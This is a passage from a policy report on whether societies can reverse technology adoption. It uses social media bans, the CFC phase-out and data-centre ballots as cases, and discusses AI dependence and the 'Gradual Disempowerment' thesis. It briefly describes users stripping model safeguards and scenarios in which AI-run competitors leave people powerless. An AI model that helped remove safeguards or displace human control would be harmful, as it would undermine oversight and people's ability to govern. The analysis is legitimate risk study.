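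These surveys compare the same young people before and after the ban, but don't include a similar group from somewhere without a ban. Children tend to use social media more as they get older, so the raw figures may somewhat understate the ban's effect. Even so, the effect was modest, and most children told eSafety that their wellbeing had changed little or not at all.

Weak enforcement by the platforms seems to explain more of the result than children's skill at getting round the rules. Half of the children who still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said it had estimated their age wrongly. Some did get round the rules, and 37.1% had listed their age as 16 or over. The result therefore does not show that children were too attached to social media for any law to work.

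The ban also seems to have eased the social pressure that helped keep children on the platforms, which individual families could not do. A child joins partly because other children are there, much as in Arthur's model, so a family that refuses alone leaves its child out. After the ban began, the share of children who thought that those without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. The share of parents who felt pressure to go along with what other parents allowed fell from 22.6% to 17.3%. These changes are early and fairly small.

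There were also drawbacks. Children used messaging services and online games more often, and the share of parents who did not know their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. A ban that makes use less visible to parents could make some harms harder to notice.

Australia has spent much of 2026 trying to enforce its ban on social media for under-16s. The maximum fine is 49.5 million Australian dollars, and *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the government announced plans in June to double it. *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations* (Hutchinson, 2026), citing a Bloomberg report, says the government now plans to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. To win in court, the regulator has to show which steps were open to a company, what they would have cost and which ones the company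 took. In November the country's highest court heard challenges to the law, including one from the message board Reddit.

Meta says it has removed 1,536,000 under-16 accounts from Facebook and Instagram since the ban began, but The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) notes that the regulator had found most teenagers still using social media. The regulator is now conducting its twelve-month survey, and an official review of the law is due by December 2027. Australia has shown that a legislature can restrict a technology after mass adoption, but not yet that the restriction can change what most children do.

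### How governments reversed the use of ozone-depleting chemicals

Thomas Midgley, the General Motors engineer who discovered that tetraethyl lead reduces engine knock, also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in 1928. CFCs are neither toxic nor flammable, so they looked much safer than the gases used in earlier refrigerators, such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans, foam and air conditioning.

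In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Oregon passed a ban on CFC spray cans in 1975, and the US government banned most of them in 1978. World production of CFCs fell for a time, but other uses grew, and by the mid-1980s it was back near its 1974 level. CFCs were by then part of equipment all over the world, as leaded petrol had been in the 1950s.

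Governments then took the unusual step of phasing out CFCs. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which froze consumption of the main CFCs and then required industrial countries to halve it by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to end consumption by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. Except for a few uses such as asthma inhalers, industrial countries met their deadline, 22 years after Molina and Rowland's paper.

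Regulators had an easier target with CFCs than in the other cases. Five companies made almost all of the CFCs in the United States, and one of them, DuPont, was the world's largest producer. Governments could control production at a few factories without policing hundreds of millions of refrigerators. A small group of producers can also change their position together. DuPont opposed strict controls for years, but in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

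Substitutes for CFCs were available, partly because of the rules. Spray cans could use other gases or a simple pump. Refrigeration was harder, and DuPont had cut back its research on alternatives around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, then resumed it once a treaty seemed probable. Governments that wait for a perfect substitute before acting may wait a long time, since companies have little reason to develop one for a market that does not exist.

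Scientists could also measure the harm. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above its Halley research station had fallen by about a third. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts ozone among the difficult cases, because the way CFCs caused damage was new to science and the chemicals were already in wide use. But it adds that the damage depended mainly on physics and chemistry and hardly at all on how people behaved, whereas the effects of smartphones and social media on adolescents depend heavily on how people use them. Rival governments can check a single measurement of ozone loss, but no single measurement shows whether childhood has become worse.

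Finally, the treaty made it easy to tighten the limits. Expert panels had to review the evidence at least every four years. The parties could then vote to speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list, and the vote bound every member without a new treaty going to each parliament. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, and a fund paid for by industrial countries helped poorer ones to switch. Each step towards control made the next one easier, because companies that had invested in substitutes now gained from stricter limits on CFCs.

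The success has limits. CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere, and scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover until around 2066. Some substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the parties agreed to cut those too. Like CFCs, frontier AI has few producers, but it has no equivalent of the Halley measurements and no obvious substitute for people who rely on it.

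### Is lock-in a myth?

The best-known story about lock-in concerns the QWERTY keyboard layout, which typewriter makers settled on in the 1870s. In the 1930s the psychologist August Dvorak designed an alternative that he said was much faster, but hardly anyone switched. The economic historian Paul David popularized the story in 1985, arguing that early accidents had committed the world to a worse design.

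Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, examined the records of typing experiments and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. The most impressive result for Dvorak's layout came from a US Navy trial in which Dvorak himself seems to have been involved. In three ergonomic studies they cite, his layout was only 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% ahead of QWERTY.

A gain of that size may not be worth the time it takes to retrain. In a US government trial in the 1950s, typists needed about 100 hours of practice on the new layout to get back to their old speed. If they then became 5% faster, they would save 0.05 hours for every hour of typing, and would need 100 ÷ 0.05 = 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time typing, to recover the practice time. People who stay with QWERTY are probably making a reasonable choice, so lock-in isn't needed to explain why they stay.

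Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) goes further, arguing that living standards could hardly have risen for so long with so few interruptions if luck decided which technologies win. This is a fair point against the idea that markets choose more or less at random, but it does not show that bad choices are rare or short-lived. For example, American living standards rose through most of the decades in which leaded petrol was poisoning the country's children.

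Of the four cases, only leaded petrol clearly passes Liebowitz and Margolis's test for harmful lock-in, which requires that a better alternative was known and feasible at the time. Its dangers were known before it went on sale, and General Motors' own engineers had found that blending petrol with alcohol also prevented knocking. Alcohol cost more, but only because the price of leaded petrol didn't include the damage to health. The case probably involved both pollution and lock-in: companies started selling the fuel because others bore the harm, and it was hard to remove later because engines and refineries depended on it. An economist might still reasonably call it pollution and not lock-in.

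The other three cases do not pass the test. Light-water reactors may have beaten better designs, but nobody can show that they did. CFCs were safer than the gases they replaced, and when manufacturers adopted them, no one knew that they damaged the ozone layer. Researchers have not settled how much harm social media does, and the first large test of an alternative is only a year old.

### How often does this happen?

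These four histories cannot show how often gradual adoption goes badly, because they were picked for their outcomes. People remember leaded petrol because it went badly and the ozone treaty because it worked. Three bad outcomes would be alarming if they came from ten technologies, but much less so if they came from a thousand.

In many less famous cases, a technology spread gradually, caused harm and then came under control. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites estimates that pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed 23,600 people in 2004 and, after regulators tightened the rules, 13,200 in 2010. It describes this as the usual pattern for familiar kinds of pollution, with regulation starting late and then catching up. It counts such cases as successes only where the environment can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or permanent damage.

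To estimate how often gradual adoption closes off a society's choices, a researcher would have to list the technologies that were new in a given year, such as 1920, and follow all of them, including those that nobody now has reason to write about.

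## Is AI already becoming hard to reverse?

Nobody can recall an AI model once its weights are public, but people could still reverse much of the other use of AI with some difficulty. Five things could make reversal very difficult: published models, the systems that organisations build around AI, the money already spent on data centres, the loss of human skills, and users' attachment to particular models. Some of these obstacles fade with time, while others grow.

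### Five kinds of dependence

In November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on American companies' use of Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. A company can adapt such a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Users can also remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

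The chairmen cite Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer judged too dangerous for general release. Five months later, an American AI company reported that a downloadable model from the Chinese developer Zhipu was about as good at building complete exploits, the programs attackers use to take advantage of security flaws. Withholding Mythos Preview had delayed public access to this ability by perhaps five months, and no government can now withdraw it. But old copies matter less as better models appear, so it is still worth deciding whether to publish the next one.

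A company that has built a model into its products can remove it, but may have trouble finding every copy. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. She summarises the committees as warning that removing such models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In their foreword, however, the chairmen use those terms about telecoms equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers kept buying after an official warning in 2012 and which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. Replacing an AI model, the chairmen write, "can take months of work", and tracing the models derived from it is far harder than finding a piece of equipment.

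Even a firm that removes every Chinese model might only replace them with American ones, and it would then depend on AI as much as before. The committees want the United States to build an alternative for such firms to switch to. For government, they recommend a more preventive step, barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Giving up AI altogether would be much harder. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so they would have to hire many more programmers, who would need to learn software written by AI.

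Data centres are hard to reverse because their owners cannot recover the money they spent building them. Amazon said in February 2026 that it expected to spend about $200 billion on capital projects that year, much of it for AI. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build and $1 billion a year to run, and earns $1.5 billion a year for ten years. Its investors lose $5 billion overall and would not have built it had they known. But once it is built, closing it would lose them another $0.5 billion a year, so they keep it open and look for customers. Workers also come to depend on the construction. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction tied to data centres has added 319,000 US jobs above the previous trend, according to a December 2026 report in Fortune.

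This obstacle shrinks over time unless companies keep investing. They typically write off servers over about five or six years, so a government could reduce the country's computing power by refusing new data centres, without shutting the old ones. The buildings and power connections would last longer than the servers.

Rebuilding a workforce's skills takes longer than rebuilding servers. Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, and by 18% over two years, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. Press reports link the fall to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs, though some of the fall may be a correction after years of rapid growth. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a cycle that could make such a fall hard to reverse: people who expect AI to take over a task stop training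 for it, and the resulting shortage gives employers more reason to use AI. If students returned in autumn 2027, most would not graduate until 2031.

Users can also resist the withdrawal of a model they like. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users protested that they had lost a companion, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. Their attachment delayed GPT-4o's withdrawal from ChatGPT by six months, to February 2026, when OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Attachment could be a larger obstacle for a government that wanted to restrict AI companions in general, because users would have no newer model to move to. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) says that the rise of AI companions and the effects of models that flatter their users took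 most observers by surprise.

### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues discuss a deeper kind of irreversibility, in which people keep the formal right to change course but lose the power to use it. They first observe that economies and governments serve human interests fairly well, though not automatically. People steer these institutions deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy, and they also have influence because the institutions cannot run without them.

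Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because firms need their work. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour. Governments likewise need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. They also need consent, since tax collection relies on most people complying without force. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that states' dependence on their citizens pushed them to become more responsive to those citizens.

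AI could weaken that dependence even if nobody intends it. A firm that replaces staff with cheaper AI puts pressure on its competitors to do the same, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Each replacement may be sensible on its own, like each trip that Ithaca's travellers made by car. But as institutions need people less, they have less reason to look after them. The closest existing comparison is the rentier state, a country whose government lives on income such as oil revenue and can neglect its taxpayers. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. If its security forces were also automated, it would no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

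The obvious remedies may only move the problem from the economy to politics. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. Citizens would have money again, but they would depend on the state for it while the state depended less and less on them. Culture could also shift as AI systems produced more of what people read and watched, including what they read about AI. Companies could use their profits from automation to influence politics and public opinion.

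Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people may be richer than today and still vote, but officials rely on AI for advice, drafting and enforcement, and elections change little. In the extreme one, AI-run competitors keep people from securing land, energy or food. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

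The argument also gives a reason to be less confident in small steps than Lindblom was. His watchdogs could bargain for their groups partly because other people needed something from those groups. A union, for example, gains little by threatening to strike if its employer can operate without its members.

### Would people really lose control?

Tom Davidson, an AI risk researcher, replies in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that people can lose their wages without losing control of the economy. If AI systems earn nothing for themselves, all income goes to the humans who own the capital. He expects this to concentrate power in a small group, but sees little reason why the leaders of states and AI companies would let themselves lose control too, provided their AI systems did what they wanted. He guesses that a future in which the technical problem of controlling AI is solved but everyone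 still loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

This is a good objection to the claim about humanity as a whole, but most citizens would lose their influence either way. Owning shares would not fully protect them, because property rights depend on a state to enforce them, and people who lose their savings can recover by working only if someone still wants their work.

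Davidson also thinks people can respond to a gradual problem as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have powerful AI to help. The Collingridge dilemma suggests a difficulty with waiting, which is worse here because the people who would have to respond may be losing their leverage in the meantime. It is uncertain whether AI would help them enough. In a discussion titled *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a co-author of the original paper said the main empirical question is whether collective action gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter. For example, AI diplomats might help countries in an arms race reach a settlement, or they might find cleverer ways for those countries to threaten each other.

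Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so a trend may stall or reverse. He is surely right that a forecast without opposition is unrealistic. But the timing of opposition matters as much as its strength, because it has to come while people still have something to withhold.

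Other writers doubt that states will ever stop needing people, or that voters will lose control of the state. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in *AI as Social Technology*, a May 2026 essay, that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a bureaucracy without humans. *How to Count AIs* (2026) answers the worry by noting that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections may continue but doubt that the results would still determine what the state does.

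The evidence from oil states is inconclusive. Norway remained a democracy after oil made it rich, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still taxes wages. Its history gives some support to acting early. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends passing a tax on AI use before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. The tax would protect public revenue, but it would not by itself restore the need for citizens' work.

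### Does slow adoption leave time to choose?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think societies have much more time than most warnings imply. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the two computer scientists compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world slowly. They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products and from people's decisions to adopt them, and argue that each has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, with people and organisations remaining in control.

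They have since kept the central claim while giving more weight to what could overturn it. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI. He adds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI's capabilities do. They report that expert reviewers rejected research papers by frontier AI agents, so they do not think AI can yet do open-ended research. They also say that slowing change can gain valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

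Adoption figures for 2026 only partly support the claim that AI is already becoming hard to reverse. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts self-reported use of generative AI at 62% in May 2026. Nearly 90% of those users used it every week, but only a quarter used it every day, or about 15% of all respondents. Two surveys of use at work found continued growth towards 50%, while another found a decline.

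AI has spread quickly but, for most people, not very deeply. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix, and finds that people are adopting AI faster than most earlier technologies. But the historian Lee Vinsel, in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), calls the way people are adopting it ordinary, even boring. Both can be right, because anyone can open a free account in a minute, while reorganising an institution such as a hospital takes years. The number of users is therefore a poor measure of how hard it would be to stop using AI.

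Slow reorganisation leaves time for decisions about work, schools and public services, but it helps much less with published model weights, since a single skilled attacker can do harm with a model that most firms have never heard of. Investors also build data centres well ahead of demand, and students abandon a career before AI has taken over the jobs. Software may be another early exception to slow diffusion. Narayanan acknowledges that programmers and AI researchers are the first to face the question of how to adapt. Even with decades to act, people may not use them, as leaded petrol showed.

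### Which choices are still open?

Governments can no longer remove capable general-purpose AI from circulation, because too many people hold copies of published models for any public body to find them all. Governments can still decide how people may use those models.

Keeping a working alternative to AI is becoming harder, faster in some places than in others. A hospital that still trains staff to work without AI can reverse its decision to use it next year. A software company that has stopped hiring junior programmers may need several years, because experienced programmers have to start as junior ones. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a loss of citizens' bargaining power would also be hard to reverse, though nobody has yet shown that this power has fallen far. They propose tracking it through measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

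Societies can still decide whether developers may publish the weights of more capable models, whether to permit new data centres, and how far AI may replace officials, police and judges. They can also ban particular uses after these have spread. An EU ban on AI that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* reports that Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, led the push for the ban.

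The ban covers selling, supplying and using such systems, and companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Providers must also build in adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, before putting a system on the EU market (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Legislators could therefore act without recalling every image model that people had already downloaded.

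Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI nudification has only just begun. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported on 3 December, one day into the ban, that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge the ban, but Australia's experience with social media suggests that regulators will have to pursue providers for some time. Private use on home computers will be harder to police, because someone with a downloaded model doesn't need a website.

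## What do polls, ballots and everyday use say about public consent to AI?

More than a billion people use AI, so one could argue that the public has already consented to it. Economists often trust what people do over what they tell a pollster, because answering a question takes little effort, while a tool takes time to learn and sometimes money to buy. By that reasoning, such widespread use should count for more than any survey.

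### Does using AI mean agreeing to it?

People who use a chatbot every week presumably find it useful, and a government that took it away would have to justify that to them. But each of them decided to use it under conditions that other people had set. Suppose a freelance translator earns £500 a week while no translator uses AI. If she alone adopts it, she works faster and earns £650. If her rivals adopt it and she does not, she loses clients and earns £300. If they all adopt it, prices fall and everyone earns £400.

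Each translator earns more by using AI, whatever the others do, so they all adopt it and end up £100 a week poorer than before. Their customers may gain more from cheap translation than the translators lose, so the example does not prove that anyone should have stopped them. But we cannot tell from the translators' AI subscriptions which outcome they would have voted for. An employee whose manager requires the tool has even less choice.

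A user also accepts only the tool on offer. Users can't choose slower development through a subscription, or subscribe on condition that the next model passes a safety test. People can use AI and still want tighter rules for it, just as people who drive to work every day can want a lower speed limit. AI affects some people who don't use it, such as a job applicant whose CV is rejected by an employer's software.

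Many people seem to use AI while thinking it is advancing too quickly. Stanford researchers who track adoption put use of generative AI at 62% in May 2026, and 63% of American adults said in February that AI was advancing too quickly. If both figures described the same people, at least 25% of them (62 + 63 − 100) would do both. The two surveys were separate, so this is only a rough guide.

### What Americans tell pollsters

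Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a survey of US adults from 17 to 23 February. In it, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said "at about the right pace", 2% said "too slowly" and 16% were not sure. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71% thought AI was moving too fast.

These are large majorities, but "too quickly" can mean many things. One person may fear losing a job, another may be tired of chatbots appearing in every app, and a third may worry about human extinction. They might not support the same policy, and the question does not measure what they would give up for a slower pace.

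Poll questions about particular policies are more informative, though the answers depend heavily on the alternative offered. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a US think tank that favours regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters over two days, using opt-in online panels. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the results of three questions, each a choice between two policies for the most advanced AI.

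| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards | Ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

A temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved them safe, had the support of 63% of voters when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. As a group, these voters ranked standards first, the ban second and no regulation last. Whoever chooses the alternative can therefore make the ban look popular or unpopular.

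The same caution applies to a poll on the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. In September 2026 Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about it. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% supported the proposal, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. These figures cover the pause and the ban together, so it is unclear how many people wanted only one. Some supporters might also have preferred mandatory standards if the pollsters had offered them.

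The AI Policy Institute's most lopsided results have a different weakness, which is that they come from statements that are hard to disagree with because they mention no drawbacks. In its survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. The institute did better when it asked people to choose between policies, because it presented the strongest objection to each option and named drawbacks such as slower innovation. But respondents still had only a moment to weigh those drawbacks, whereas members of a citizens' assembly hear evidence first.

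### How much do voters care?

A majority can hold an opinion without caring much about it. On 29 October 2026 the pollster TrueDot.ai surveyed 1,952 registered voters for OpenAI, which has an interest in the answers. TrueDot asked a random half of them how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% reported any influence.

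Alex Lundry, who runs a tracker of data centre ballots, thinks many people will say an issue mattered unless they are first given the chance to say it made no difference (Lundry, 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*). OpenAI sponsored the survey, which is a reason to treat it as a whole with caution, but sponsorship cannot easily explain a 24-point gap between two random halves of the same sample.

Only 3% of TrueDot's respondents named data centres as the most important issue in their vote, ranking the subject 14th out of 15. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but 90% said the same of government corruption and 89% of the cost of living. Elected officials risk little by disappointing a large majority on AI if most of those voters choose between candidates on other grounds.

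### The votes of 3 November 2026

On the day of the US midterm elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a newsletter from the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. The side that wanted limits won 40 of them. Ohio had the most measures.

Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 that would have helped data centres or expressed support for them. Nine of the 41 measures were advisory, so they count as consultation. Most of the others created decision points, because the result bound the local authority.

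Lundry uses a different list, with 47 measures, and finds that the restrictive side won all but one of those too. The lists differ partly because he counts seven moratoriums or pauses in Maine. The median vote for restriction on his list was about 77%.

| Kind of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to have data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
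| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power demand | 14 | 71% |
| Rules on how to approve large projects | 5 | 51% |
| Financial conditions for tax breaks | 1 | 87% |

Voters were much more willing to refuse a data centre than to adopt a procedure for deciding on one. In Grove City, Ohio, a rule requiring a public vote on very large developments passed with only 55%. Such weak support is a problem for anyone who wants lasting public control, because a procedure would also apply to projects not yet proposed. Setting conditions was far more popular in Perry, Ohio, where 87% voted to require developers seeking certain tax breaks to offer the community financial guarantees. One vote is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the AI Policy Institute's finding that support for a local ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative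 was a data centre whose AI systems had to meet safety and other rules.

The only defeat for the restrictive side came in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people. Its voters decided 325 to 105 against a plan to require independent reviews and public hearings for large projects. Newspapers called this a vote in favour of data centres, but the mayor, who opposed the plan, disputes this. The result did not affect the data centre already under construction there (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*).

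Harwood's residents had little chance to decide on that project. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the new rules, says residents learned of it about three weeks before construction began in September 2025. The mayors of Harwood and nearby Fargo had signed confidentiality agreements with the developer, Applied Digital, in July (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*). The company says it holds far more public meetings than the law requires.

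### Were these votes about AI?

Voters seem to have cared more about electricity bills than about AI. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centres, 23% named higher bills, 15% the harms of AI, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. Pollsters at the University of Houston found that 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their bill. Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people he met on doorsteps almost always brought up utility bills and data centres (*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026).

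Lundry therefore calls it an election about the cost of living, with data centres as something voters could see and vote against. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) disagrees, citing exit polls in which a majority called data centres a top issue. Lundry's reading is more convincing for the country as a whole, because the same voters ranked several other issues higher. It is less complete for the towns that held ballots, where many people also wanted more control. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said politicians' failure to listen had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the data centres themselves.

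The local results also come mostly from places where opponents were already organised, since citizens' initiatives started more than half of the measures. But opposition is common elsewhere too. In exit polls for both NBC and CBS, 76% of voters opposed having a data centre in their community.

### Why data centres reached the ballot

Data centres need local permission, so residents of many American towns can challenge them. In February 2026 the council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres so that a developer could build a data centre. Opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures to force a vote and handed in 1,529. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but in November about 80% of voters chose to overturn the rezoning.

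Releasing an AI model involves no site or rezoning, so residents have nothing comparable to challenge. Petitioning is also harder at the state level than locally. Volunteers can collect a thousand signatures in a town in a few weeks, but campaigners for a statewide ban on large data centres in Ohio needed 413,487, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

Residents' power to force a local vote also has gaps. In Independence, Missouri, opponents tried to force a vote on tax incentives for a data centre, but a judge ruled that the ordinance was not open to a referendum. In Mason, Michigan, residents petitioned against the city's data centre rules, which they considered too weak. The council repealed the rules itself, which cancelled the vote and left the council free to pass them again.

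### What happened after the votes

Some of the new limits may have come too late for the projects that prompted them. In Trenton, Ohio, about 80% of voters backed a ban on data centres that need more than 25 megawatts of power. The property company Prologis was already building one that would need 250 megawatts. It sued the city on 12 November, arguing that the ban cannot lawfully apply to the project because it already has permits and Prologis has spent more than $42 million on it (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*).

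Prologis relies on the principle of vested rights, which protects a developer who has obtained valid permits and spent heavily because of them. The city issued a zoning certificate for the project in December 2025, nearly eleven months before the vote, and residents' lawyers have demanded that it be revoked. If Prologis wins, the vote will apply to future data centres in Trenton but not to the one most voters had in mind. On the day of the lawsuit, planners in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, approved a data centre under the city's old rules because the developers had applied before the council tightened them.

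Boise, Idaho, acted earlier in the process. Its council approved a moratorium on very large data centres on 10 November, when no developer had applied to build one. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, also reports that Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its own moratorium to 30 June 2027.

Even if a local ban survives in court, the developer may build in the next town instead. Boise's mayor, Lauren McLean, said that very large data centres don't belong anywhere in Idaho and that she was acting because the state had no moratorium.

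But if enough towns refuse, they could slow AI in a way no voter was asked to approve. Researchers at Stockton University found that New Jersey voters were split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, while 65% opposed one in their own town. If every town followed its own majority, there would be nowhere to build data centres, even though the same voters were divided about whether the country should have them. This is Kahn's tyranny of small decisions in reverse, with local refusals in place of purchases.

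A state can consider the total, but its voters may not get the final say. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports that Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on data centres earlier in 2026, but a veto stopped it. In November, several Maine towns voted for their own pauses.

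## What did technology assessment offices achieve?

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects to inform public decisions. Several governments set up offices to do it from the 1970s onwards. Some changed what legislators knew, and occasionally how they voted. But no office could make anyone wait for its findings, so none could create a decision point by itself.

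### The Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1960s, members of the US Congress had to judge plans for supersonic airliners and missile defences largely on the word of the officials who wanted to build them. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to get independent advice, including early warning of harmful effects. Some critics thought such warning was impossible because nobody can know a new technology's long-term effects. The management writer Peter Drucker predicted a fiasco, according to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*.

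A board of twelve members of Congress, six from each chamber and split equally between the parties, governed the US Office of Technology Assessment. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate every two years. The equal split did not guarantee trust, because in the early years board members could place their own staff in the office. In 1977 a Republican resigned from the board, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy had made it a "one-man operation". The next director, Russell Peterson, took control of hiring, and the office's reputation improved.

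A study usually began when the chair of a congressional committee and its senior member from the other party asked for one. Princeton University's *The Assessment Process* describes what followed. OTA's staff checked that they had the resources and that both political parties were interested, and the board decided whether to go ahead. The staff then recruited a panel of experts and people with a stake in the subject. The panel met two or three times to criticise the work but did not have to agree on anything. After outside experts had reviewed the draft, the board authorised its release.

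Reports from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) set out options for Congress and generally avoided recommending one. This helped OTA keep the confidence of both parties, but it also produced some weak analysis. In 1993 OTA staff reviewed 18 reports that their managers had picked as good examples. On a five-point scale, they gave the reports 3.8 for explaining the problem and 2.8 for presenting the options. Eight of the reports listed options without analysing their effects, and congressional staff said such lists were hardly worth including.

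OTA produced about 750 publications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Its budget peaked at $21.3 million in 1995, roughly 1% of what Congress spent on itself.

### A study that changed the law

The Office of Technology Assessment's study of lie detectors had an unusually clear effect. The Reagan administration wanted to use polygraph tests more widely, including to screen government employees with access to secrets. On 3 February 1983, a House committee asked the office to assess the evidence that the tests worked. The staff reviewed existing research and ran no experiments of their own, which helped them finish *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) by November.

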